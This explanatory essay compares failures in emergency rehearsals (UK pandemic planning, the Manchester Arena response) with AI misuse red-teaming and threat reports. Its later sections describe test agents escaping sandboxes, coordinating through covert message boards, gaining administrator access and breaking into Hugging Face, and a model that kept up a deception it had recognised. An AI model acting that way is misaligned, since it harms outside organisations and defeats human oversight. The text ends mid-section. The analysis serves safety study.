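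The government's only UK-wide plan for a pandemic was an influenza strategy that the Department of Health published in 2011 and never updated. Its authors assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. For the population of 2020, that comes to

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

They also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so the strategy contained very little about trying to stop one. Its aim was to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

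Officials thought the strategy would also work for other respiratory diseases, and their slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted the strategy. Their risk assessments also followed the UK's, and Scottish officials mostly just replaced the UK's population figures with Scottish ones. Four governments were therefore relying on one scenario, and none had its own list of risks that might have exposed the gap.

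Some of the missing measures existed on a small scale. NHS England's programme for rare and dangerous infections routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. The 2019 scenario for a new disease even assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. But planners kept this programme separate from their work on pandemics, so nobody prepared to trace contacts on the scale a pandemic would require.

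Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning to manage the deaths instead of preventing them was a far bigger error than planning for influenza. He has an interest in this question, because he had been responsible for the strategy for a year and a half and Hallett partly blames him for its flaws. But he is probably right, because a plan to hold back influenza would have included at least some of what the country needed against a coronavirus, while the actual plan would have let either virus spread.

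Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the Department of Health had a national plan for dealing with SARS. Hallett asked for it, did not receive it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed. She obtained only two interim plans from public health agencies, one of which was for internal use only. An exercise to rehearse the national plan could have exposed the problem quickly, because the organisers would have needed a copy.

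### What the pandemic exercises found

The exercises were broader than the strategy in one respect, since not all of them involved influenza. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise about an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Among other things, they asked for a plan weighing quarantine against self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a patient. Exercise Cygnus, that October, was a much larger rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. It led to the conclusion that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic.

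Officials did too little with these findings. By June 2020, after the first wave of Covid-19 had peaked, they had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus. Hallett reports that the 2011 strategy did not take into account lessons from any later exercise, or from other countries' experience of SARS, MERS and Ebola. Officials recorded in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", which the inquiry learned meant only a minor update.

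The figure of eight out of 22 is the best-known evidence that the government ignored its exercises, but it probably overstates how much Cygnus could have helped the response to Covid-19. The Cygnus scenario began several weeks into a pandemic, with the virus already widespread. Completing all 22 recommendations would have helped hospitals and care homes cope with large numbers of sick and dying people, but would have done much less to create the mass testing and contact tracing that the country lacked. The lessons of Alice were closer to what the country needed.

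The order of events suggests that narrow rehearsal did not create the problem. Influenza headed the list by 2005, shaped the strategy in 2011 and only then supplied the scenario for Cygnus. The choice of a single scenario explains most of what was missing in 2020, and would have done so even if nobody had held an exercise. Unheeded lessons explain why the gap remained after officials had spent a day discussing a coronavirus.

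Exercises might still have done harm by reassuring people, but the largest one, Cygnus, had concluded that Britain was not well prepared. According to Hallett, many people in Britain and abroad believed in 2019 that the country was among the best prepared in the world, and an international index published that year ranked it highly. People who believed this did so despite Cygnus or without knowing what it had found.

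Hallett's first report shows that officials underestimated the threats they had not planned for. The damage came from what the government chose to build, and exercises played only a small part in it. Because the report deals with preparation, it cannot establish whether officials who read the early news from Wuhan misjudged it because they had influenza in mind.

### The rehearsals in Manchester

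At 10:31 p.m. on 22 May 2017, as people were leaving an Ariana Grande concert at the Manchester Arena, a man blew himself up in the City Room, the foyer outside the arena's main doors. His bomb contained about 3,000 metal nuts and other small items. It killed 22 people and physically injured another 237.

Greater Manchester Police had taken part in the two earlier exercises. The Independent reported from the public inquiry that Exercise Winchester Accord, in May 2016, simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. Its planners had in mind the Paris attacks of November 2015. Two months after Winchester Accord, Exercise Sherman simulated a terrorist attack in the City Room itself.

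Operation Plato was the national plan for an attack like the one in Winchester Accord, a "marauding" attack in which armed terrorists move from place to place, killing as they go. When the police declare Plato, they send armed officers and divide the area into zones. Only suitably trained firearms officers may enter a hot zone, as The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* explains. Specialist crews may enter a warm zone, where the danger has eased but could return. A cold zone is safe enough for everybody else. The plan can work only if the police tell the ambulance and fire services that they have declared it and where the zones are.

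In Manchester, the decision to declare Plato belonged to the force duty officer, the inspector in charge of the police control room, who that night was Dale Sexton. There was no gunman, but Sexton received reports of one and of gunshot injuries, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021). He declared Plato about 16 minutes after the explosion, according to BBC News' *UK: Manchester response 'not as expected', counter-terror boss says*.

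### Did training invent the gunman?

A year before the bombing, the police had rehearsed an attack by bombers and gunmen. When the bomb went off, they responded as if gunmen were present. This might suggest that exercises narrow people's judgement.

The reports of gunshots are a simpler explanation. In *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 2*, the public inquiry's report on the emergency response, Saunders (2022) summarises expert evidence that likens being struck by a bomb fragment to being shot. A fragment can leave a small surface wound and do devastating damage inside. The bomb contained thousands of pieces of metal, so people in the City Room might understandably have thought that somebody had been shooting. According to The Independent, Saunders concluded that Sexton was correct to declare Plato, even though the reports of gunshots were wrong.

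Andrea Bradbury, who had retired as a counter-terrorism police officer two months before the attack, was in the City Room to collect her daughter. She told the inquiry that she knew immediately that a bomb had exploded and never thought a firearm was involved. Her main fear was a second bomb. Although the blast had injured her legs, she rang a counter-terrorism officer in Lancashire three times, because she thought senior officers should know that there had been a single explosion. Her career in counter-terrorism evidently did not lead her to assume there were gunmen, but she had been a few yards from the blast, while Sexton had to rely on what other people told him.

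The training duty officers received also makes it hard to argue that they had rehearsed too much. In a 2016 national review, police inspectors found that most force duty officers felt ill-equipped to deal with a terrorist attack. *Manchester police warned in 2016 over terrorism strategy, arena inquiry hears* (2021) quotes one who had received two days' training on commanding vehicle pursuits and "approximately one to two hours" on marauding attacks. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* adds that Greater Manchester Police had given its unarmed officers no training in awareness of Plato.

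Training may still have influenced Sexton's estimate without changing his decision. Suppose (all these figures are invented) that one in four bombings of crowds also involves gunmen, and that reports of gunshot wounds reach the control room in 90% of attacks with gunmen and 45% of attacks without them, because fragment wounds can be mistaken for gunshot wounds. Because the reports are twice as likely when there are gunmen, they raise the probability of gunmen from 25% to 40%. If Winchester Accord had persuaded an officer that half of all such attacks involve gunmen, the same reports would raise his estimate to 67%. He ought to send armed police at once in either case.

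### The plan that nobody reviewed

The police then had to find out whether the reports were true. Saunders concludes that this part of the response started well. Armed officers arrived in numbers, quickly established that there were no armed terrorists in the City Room, and guarded its entrances. Some of the credit reasonably belongs to the exercises, since armed officers practise this kind of deployment, though nobody can say how much.

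Their findings should have changed the estimate a great deal. Suppose armed officers had only a 5% chance of searching the room, meeting nobody and hearing no shots if a gunman was at large, but were almost certain to find nothing if there was no gunman. The officer whose estimate started at 40% should then have lowered it to about 3%, and the one who started at 67% should have lowered it to about 9%. Any bias from training would have mattered much less after the search than before it, provided somebody used the results.

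The table shows how little use anyone made of them. Apart from the time of Sexton's declaration, it follows the chronology in Saunders.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31 p.m. | The bomb explodes |
| About 10:47 | Sexton declares Operation Plato |
| 10:58 | The first ambulance reaches the building |
| 11:15 | The police tell the ambulance service's tactical commander that a suicide bomber was responsible and that it was not a shooting |
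| 11:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 12:15 a.m. | The police tell a fire officer at their headquarters that they have declared Plato |
| 12:15 | The fire service's control room tells another fire officer that the police have not declared it |
| 12:18 | The police tell the ambulance service's tactical commander about Plato |
| 12:36 | The first fire engine reaches the building |
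| 12:54 | A police commander at the scene describes it as "warm going cold" |

The ambulance service's tactical commander heard at 11:15 that nobody had been shooting, and an hour later that the police had declared Plato, the plan for a marauding gunman. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the inquiry's 12 key findings, including Sexton's failures to tell the other services about Plato and to keep it under review. He and others also failed to consider dividing the scene into zones.

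The people best able to judge the danger were in the City Room, where unarmed police officers were working without protection. The police commander there thought it was safe enough for other rescuers to do the same. The firearms officers agreed, and so did the only paramedic to enter in the first 44 minutes. Saunders found that nobody asked the commander or the firearms officers for their view. Only three paramedics ever went into the room to treat people. Police, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Fire crews, some of whom had heard the explosion, had gathered at a station three miles away with proper stretchers and the training to help move casualties.

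Plato cannot fully explain why the firefighters and paramedics stayed away, because neither service knew about the declaration until after midnight. By then the last living casualty had been out of the City Room for more than half an hour. Cancelling Plato at 11:15 would not by itself have sent anybody in. The other services lacked the police's up-to-date view of the danger. Anyone reviewing the declaration would have had to ask the officers in the room for that view, and could then have passed it on. The failure to review the plan did harm mainly because it meant nobody asked for that view or passed it on.

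Sexton gave the inquiry a different explanation for his silence, testifying that he had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services because he feared they would withdraw their staff. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that Saunders did not accept this and concluded that Sexton had forgotten to tell them because he had too much to do. If Sexton's account was true, he had at least noticed that the plan did not fit the facts. But he could then have told the other services about the declaration and explained that rescuers were already working in the room.

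### What the exercises had already found

Most of the night's failures had already come up in exercises. The inquiry's senior lawyer said that every issue from the exercises arose again on 22 May, to a greater or lesser extent.

| Weakness | How it had come to light | What happened in May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The police did not call the other services forward | Winchester Accord, May 2016 | The first fire engine arrived after more than two hours |
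| The duty officer could become overwhelmed | Inspectors' visit, November 2016 | Sexton had too much to do and did not share the declaration |

Michael Lawlor, a fire service station manager, described the Winchester Accord exercise to the inquiry. According to Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*, the fire and ambulance services had both been expecting a call from the police. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters reached the simulated attack 90 minutes late, while Sky News' *Manchester Arena inquiry* puts the delay at more than two hours for both firefighters and paramedics. A year after the exercise, Lawlor was the fire officer the police told about Plato at 12:15 a.m.

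By the night of the attack, Greater Manchester Police had three Plato plans rather than a single one to rehearse, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which to follow. Saunders called this dangerous. He also described Winchester Accord as a significant missed opportunity. In its *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022), the force admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises.

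People did not learn much faster from the real attack. More than nine months afterwards, the force's senior leaders still had not realised that Sexton had kept the declaration to himself. A specialist paramedic who had worked in the City Room prepared a presentation for colleagues on the problems she had met, but nobody used it for training. Those problems included the lack of painkillers that paramedics could give without staying to monitor the patient.

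The failure in the attack closely matched the one in the exercise. In both, the fire service waited for a call from the same police post and arrived very late. Hindsight can still make such findings look more predictive than they were, since exercises also reveal many problems that never cause trouble in a real emergency.

Winchester Accord and Sherman did much of what an exercise should do. They had the services rehearse an emergency close to the one that eventually happened, one of them in exactly the same place, and revealed several of the faults that later hampered the response. The police force did not fix the faults it found, so better-chosen scenarios would hardly have helped it.

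### Three faults that are easily confused

When a response fails, "they rehearsed the wrong thing" can mean that the exercise used the wrong scenario, that people ignored its lessons, or that responders kept following the plan after the facts had changed. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

If an organisation could have handled the emergency it expected, its main fault was preparing for the wrong scenario. By that test, Covid-19 is a less clear case than Hallett's phrase suggests. Cygnus had shown that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, so influenza might also have overwhelmed it in 2020. The wrong scenario explains why the country had no means of tracing contacts on a large scale, but not why its hospitals and care homes had so little spare capacity.

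The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's risk assessments in 2021, recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. It also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood, which is hard to estimate for rare events. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, thought it impossible to keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, and favoured investing in capabilities useful against many diseases. An exercise can test contact tracing with almost any infection, as long as the scenario starts early enough in the outbreak for tracing to make a difference.

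If somebody had recorded the same failure before the event, the lesson went unheeded. More exercises alone will not fix this, because they mostly add to the list of things to repair. Vallance proposed that critical documents should carry an expiry date, after which they must be thoroughly reviewed. In Manchester, the emergency services dealt with some of their old problems soon after the attack. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists a radio channel for all three services, which control rooms tested three times a day, and a dedicated telephone line to the police duty officer. In November 2017 the services also held a "no-notice" exercise, without warning staff. Surprise is useful because a duty officer who has had a week to prepare is much less likely to become overwhelmed. The list gives no results, so we cannot tell from it how well the changes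 worked.

A plan no longer fits the facts if people at the scene know something that would change it and the people in charge have not asked. Weick's view of plans as expectations applies best here, because commanders rely on the plan to know what sort of event they are in and may stop checking. Saunders found that nobody was in the habit of checking. Almost every senior commander told him that it was not their job to make sure subordinates had done what they should. A more senior officer who had asked the basic questions on taking command could have found out within minutes that the other services knew nothing about Plato.

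Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a plan before they have another. In early 2020 the government dropped its influenza strategy almost as soon as it began using it against the new virus, and had nothing else ready. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Covid inquiry that ministers had no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. Being willing to abandon a plan is therefore of limited use without some preparation for what to do next.

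Exercises could give commanders practice in both. Halfway through a simulated marauding attack, the controllers could report that officers have searched the building and found no gunman, then time how long the commander takes to change the zones, tell the other services and send in the stretchers.

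## Do the scenarios used to test AI for misuse limit what developers notice?

Companies that build AI models also rehearse attacks. To find out whether a criminal or a hostile government could use a model to do harm, they have people or other models play the attacker and see how the model being tested responds. The police in Manchester practised their own response, whereas these exercises test the model's. Any narrowing of attention would therefore affect the developers, who decide what to test and later what to watch for.

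Misuse here means a person using an AI system to cause harm. It does not include harm that a system causes unasked, as in the test breaches of 2026.

### From a threat model to a safeguard

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, how and why. Testers turn it into scenarios, usually sets of requests that such an attacker might make. A grader, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each response would have helped the attacker. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. Developers use the results to train the model to refuse, to build classifiers (programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones) and to decide what to look for in customers' activity after release.

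A harm that the threat model omits can be missed at any of these steps, as a real case shows. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps talked with at least 25,000 people, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The studio behind the apps advertised the service as fully human, but it used Claude, Anthropic's model, to hold the conversations and charged users for more messages.

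Anthropic does not say which fraud scenarios it had tested, but an ordinary set could easily have missed this one. A threat model that describes a lone swindler leaves out a company with staff and a listing in the app stores. Testers using it would ask the model to write a message begging a stranger for money, which the studio did not need to do. A grader reading a single reply would see a companion chatbot staying in character, because no exchange showed the deception or the charging. Monitoring based on those results would look for requests to write scam messages and find none.

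But in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character, so failing to notice was not always the problem.

The way a risk score is calculated can also hide a harm. Security teams often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains why Anthropic instead adds its three scores, for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. The paper imagines an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program. If the three scores were, say, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them would give 0 and nobody would look at the case again, while adding them would give 1.7 out of 3, high enough for somebody to notice it.

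### Which harms get tests of their own?

Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and the covert copying of a model's abilities by rival companies. Anthropic also describes testing what its models can do in cyber attacks and biology. Guru and colleagues add that the company studies the offensive cyber abilities of its most capable model before releasing it widely. Anthropic's rules also prohibit fraud and surveillance, but having a rule doesn't show the developer whether anyone would notice a customer breaking it.

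It makes sense to test first for the harms that could kill the most people. The biology tests show how a threat model shapes safeguards. Tests found that Anthropic's 2025 models were far from able to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research, so Anthropic aimed its safeguards mostly at keeping novices from recreating known biological weapons. It could not give the same assurance about later models, and it released some of them, notably Claude Fable 5, with much wider restrictions.

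Two of the cases in the report fell outside that threat model. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, and another used it to redesign several toxins. Both worked on state-supported programmes and described their aims as mostly medical. Anthropic does not claim that either meant harm. The biological classifier left their work "largely unimpeded" because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and they were experts working on new compounds.

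This is a gap in protection but poor evidence of narrowed attention. Anthropic had set the limit on purpose, since a filter that cannot detect a user's intent would also block medical research. The danger would come from assuming that nothing was going on because the classifier had flagged nothing. Anthropic's formal reason for banning both researchers was that they had used Claude from a region it does not serve, which is unrelated to toxins. It has since concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

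### What the critics object to

Some critics think a longer list of harms would not be enough. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, but AI developers mostly use it to look for flaws in a finished model. They propose that red teams start before coding begins, by asking whether the product is a good idea and how people might use it to cause harm, and continue until the product is retired. The teams would include lawyers, policy specialists and people who know the setting where customers will use the product.

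The dating apps fit this criticism well. Much of the deception lay outside the model, in the apps' payment system and in the video calls that the studio paid real people to make so that users would trust the other profiles. But even if a developer tests its own model many thousands of times, it can't rehearse every business that a customer might build around it. Some of these harms will become visible only after release, however broad the red team is.

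Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams seldom imitate real adversaries. Their evidence is a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the older practice of network red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described the earlier stages of an exercise, such as scanning a system for weak points. The network papers covered more of the stages, but none described an attack on an AI component. Real attackers will use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether or not it is an AI component.

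Published papers may be a poor guide to what developers do in private, and by 2026 at least one developer was learning from observed attackers. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers. This is better than guesswork, but such a collection includes only attackers who were caught. Tests based only on them could become another fixed library, like the 250 images that British airport screeners memorised.

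A third complaint is about who defines the harms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that in-house teams prefer the developer's categories of harm to those users might choose, and that the testers are too much alike. Standard lists of risks don't solve this, because they are too general to capture what counts as harmful in a particular country or trade.

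The last criticism is about numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They define a threat model for these tests as

M = (s, D, C)

A threat model specifies the rule for what counts as a successful attack (s), the mixture of harmful goals from which testers draw their requests (D), and the conditions (C), such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. An attack success rate estimates the chance of success under one threat model. Comparing rates from two different threat models is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

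The mix of goals in a scenario list affects what developers notice. For example, a hypothetical model might give harmful help with 2% of requests about weapons and 40% of requests about romance fraud.

| Requests in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 about weapons | 2% |
| 90 about weapons, 10 about fraud | 5.8% |
| 10 about weapons, 90 about fraud | 36.2% |

The model is the same in every row. A developer that tests only for weapons can truthfully report 2%, and could spend a year reducing that to 1% without doing anything about fraud. The grader adds further error because it only approximates the rule s. Even a grader that applies its rule perfectly is useless if the rule is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

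These critics make arguments about method and do not measure testers' attention. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI testers who work from a list of scenarios notice fewer unlisted harms than testers who do not. For now, the idea that they do is an inference from research on other people, such as those who saw the shortened fault tree.

The kind of controlled comparison described earlier would be fairly easy to run with AI models. A developer could plant listed flaws, unlisted flaws and harmless oddities in identical copies of a model, and give the list to a randomly chosen half of the testers.

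### Two teams, one list

A shared list can also give false reassurance, even when every tester is honest and competent. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many flaws they have missed.

In an invented test, one team finds 40 flaws in a model and a second team finds 30. Twenty flaws are on both teams' lists of findings. The first team therefore found two-thirds of what the second team found. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws there are, the total is

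40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain.

Suppose the developer gives both teams the same list of scenarios. They find 40 and 30 flaws again, but this time 28 of those flaws are found by both teams.

| | Teams work separately | Teams share a list |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both teams | 20 | 28 |
| Different flaws found | 50 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 43 |
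| Estimated number still unseen | 10 | 1 |
| Actual number still unseen, if there are 60 | 10 | 18 |

The list has left more flaws undiscovered but makes it look as if almost none remain. The estimate also seems more precise, because its usual margin of error shrinks from about 11 flaws either way to about 2.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The list undermines both assumptions. Suppose its scenarios can lead to only 43 of the 60 flaws, and neither team looks further. If the first team finds 40 of those 43 and the second finds 30, they would share about 28 by chance alone. The resulting estimate of 43 is correct for the flaws the list can lead to, but it leaves out the other 17. Teams with the same training or habits could produce a similar error without a list.

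A third team that has never seen the list can expose the mistake. If it finds 20 flaws, 14 of which the others had already found, the estimate becomes 42 × 20 ÷ 14, which is 60 again. This works only if the third team is about as likely to find one flaw as any other, but even a rough result would give a manager who was about to stop looking a reason to continue.

Testing with a shared list is still far better than no testing, because the developer now knows about 42 real flaws. It does harm only if the developer relies on the low estimate, for instance by cutting back on monitoring after release.

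### The case for fixed scenarios

Developers have good reasons to keep their lists. If they test each new model on the same scenarios, they can tell whether it has become safer. When testers improvise, a better score may only mean that they tested less well. Despite their criticism, Sinha and colleagues want more structure in AI red teaming, because careful threat modelling directs effort towards the most dangerous flaws and agreed procedures make a test repeatable.

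Testers without a list do not necessarily search more widely, either. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual testing is slow and inconsistent and can overlook routes of attack, while automated testing covers more ground. They write for the technology company Infosys and offer this mainly as a case for automation, but their point about manual testing is sound. Testers' habits limit what they look for, much as a list does, and colleagues cannot easily check those habits for gaps because they are not written down.

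Majumdar and colleagues accept that software can do much of this work in a structured way, so the disagreement is mostly about how much time to keep for people who are free to question the list.

Inviting the public is one way to find such people. Kennedy and colleagues describe three exercises from late 2024. The first was part of a pilot by NIST, the American standards institute, and enrolled 457 people living in the United States. They attacked three models in three set scenarios, trying to get harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers had chosen these harms in advance. If, hypothetically, a participant had noticed the meal planner asking for people's medical histories unnecessarily, that fault would not have fitted the task.

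The second exercise took place at a security conference. The organisers drew its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise and had them look for six kinds of harm from a NIST list of AI risks. Choosing people by score favours those who are good at exploiting a given scenario, and they may not be the best at noticing something outside it. But the organisers also asked the testers whether the NIST list was a useful guide. Asking this is a simple way to learn what a list leaves out, and few of the exercises described so far included anything like it.

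The third, run with Singapore's media development authority, looked for bias across nine countries and languages. This addressed a gap, since Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing happens only in English. It found new forms of a harm already on the list, which is useful but easier than finding a new harm.

Kennedy and colleagues think these exercises deliver meaningful results, though several of them helped to organise the events. To show that the public notices harms that insiders miss, they would need to have an in-house team test the same models and compare the findings. Organisers could also run a more open exercise than any of these three, in which they explain only what a product is for, ask people how it might hurt somebody, and sort the answers into categories afterwards. The results would be much harder to score, so this would suit the start of testing, when the developer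 is still writing its list.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Developers also learn about misuse by catching it, and their reports let readers roughly compare what developers expected with what people did. The best-documented case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model carry out programming tasks by itself, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

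Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

Anthropic had foreseen this kind of attack. Its tests had shown its models' cyber abilities doubling in six months, and in June 2025 it had found an attacker using Claude with humans directing it much more closely. But it was surprised by how quickly these abilities came into use on a large scale.

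How the operation was organised matters more for testing. Each task Claude received looked legitimate on its own, and the harm came from the sequence. Nearly all of the tasks could pass a test that grades one request at a time. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation, after the group had launched its campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation's full extent, and has since begun work on systems meant to detect such attacks earlier.

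Guru and colleagues show that even a very thorough list of attack techniques can fail to show how dangerous an attacker is. They compared the activity of 832 banned accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. All 13,873 observed actions matched an entry in the catalogue. The group GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the typical account, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Anyone who judged danger by counting techniques would have placed the group alongside dozens of medium-risk attackers, although it got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own scale.

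The group stood out because it used an AI agent to link the techniques together and decide what to do next, and the catalogue had no entry for that. The perfect match between actions and entries was therefore no evidence that the catalogue was complete. The match was also partly a result of Guru and colleagues including only accounts with enough detail to map.

However, they noticed the gap by asking why a case they knew to be serious looked so ordinary on the list. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect behaviour that the catalogue does not cover and is discussing changes with MITRE. Using a list evidently did not stop these analysts from noticing what it left out once they had a real case to compare it with.

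### How developers found the rest

The other cases vary in how well developers had anticipated them. The table gives examples from Anthropic's 2026 report. The middle column is a judgement based on what Anthropic or another developer already knew or had in place.

| Misuse | Had anybody anticipated it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily | Yes, a classifier covered it | The classifier blocked a request, and investigators followed it up |
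| Software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan | Yes, Anthropic was already looking for weapons development | Internal investigation |
| Political posts in Kenya disguised as public opinion | Yes, OpenAI had dealt with similar activity | A tip from OpenAI |
| AI personas on dating apps | Partly, after a smaller case in 2025 | Not stated |
| Redesign of toxins by experts | Only in part, because the classifier was built for novices and known weapons | Not stated |

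In the first row, a scenario worked as developers hope. The blocked request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Without a classifier for that danger, the investigators might not have looked.

Developers knew about spying, fraud and smuggling, so an unfamiliar subject was seldom the reason scenarios fell short. They had more difficulty with harms made up of ordinary steps, like the separate tasks in the espionage campaign. Anthropic makes the same point about a Russian buyer who used Claude to get round trade controls, since each request for a price quotation or a supplier's address looked mundane. Testing more subjects will not help much with this. Testers would need scenarios that run for days and graders who judge the whole sequence.

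Sometimes the pieces are also spread across several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that the people behind such activity typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other providers' models to suggest replies and make pictures. No developer could have found the whole scheme by testing its own model, which is one reason tips like the one about Kenya are valuable.

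Threat reports have the opposite fault to disaster inquiries, because they contain only misuse that somebody caught. Misuse that nobody was looking for would be missing from both the test scenarios and the threat reports, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the scenarios are complete. Better detection can also make misuse appear to get worse. The share of Anthropic's banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may explain some of the increase.

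A developer can partly avoid this circularity by searching in a way that does not start from a particular harm. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, whatever the subject. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The search still depended on a list of institutions, so it could not have found a dating-app studio. But a search based on dangerous topics has different gaps, so a developer that uses both is more likely to notice what either alone would miss.

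## Were real warnings overlooked during AI laboratories' attack tests in 2026?

Developers also measure how well their models can attack computers by having them attack targets in environments meant to be sealed off from the outside world. In 2026 some of these tests led to break-ins at real companies. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything outside the test, so this was not misuse. The tests were attack exercises, and the people running them had to recognise that something real was happening, as staff at NEADS had to on 11 September 2001.

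### From a note in May to a break-in in July

In the best-documented case, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI left off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see what the models could do without them. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) away from the internet and other agents.

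The table is based on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The shared service was an internal store of software that many of the sandboxes could reach. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet | Around this time, a team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
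| 27 June | Some had held administrator access to the shared service since the day before | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their activity made the shared service fail | Responders found the intrusion and took the service offline |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resumed |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | |
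| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced the attack the day before |
| 19 July | They gained further control of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Staff connected the tests to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

### The advice of 27 June

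The alert on 27 June concerned scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were leaving one another messages on the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face through a new message board on the same service.

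The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders understood at least the outline of what it had found, but the decision about what to do next was wrong.

OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason why the staff let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from employees. The staff may have thought the test called for scanning, since attack-like behaviour looks normal in an attack test. They may equally have trusted the sandboxes to hold, or thought that stopping a run was somebody else's decision. Any of these beliefs would have led to the same advice.

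OpenAI has also not published how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled that month. If there were hundreds and all the others were harmless, the advice was a more understandable mistake than if this was the only one.

Press coverage has made the order of events unclear. The summary in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI watched models escape in late May and let the evaluation continue. According to the technical report, a team noticed the internet access in May, and the advice not to stop came a month later. The gap matters because the activity in May happened during training.

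### Real and part of the test

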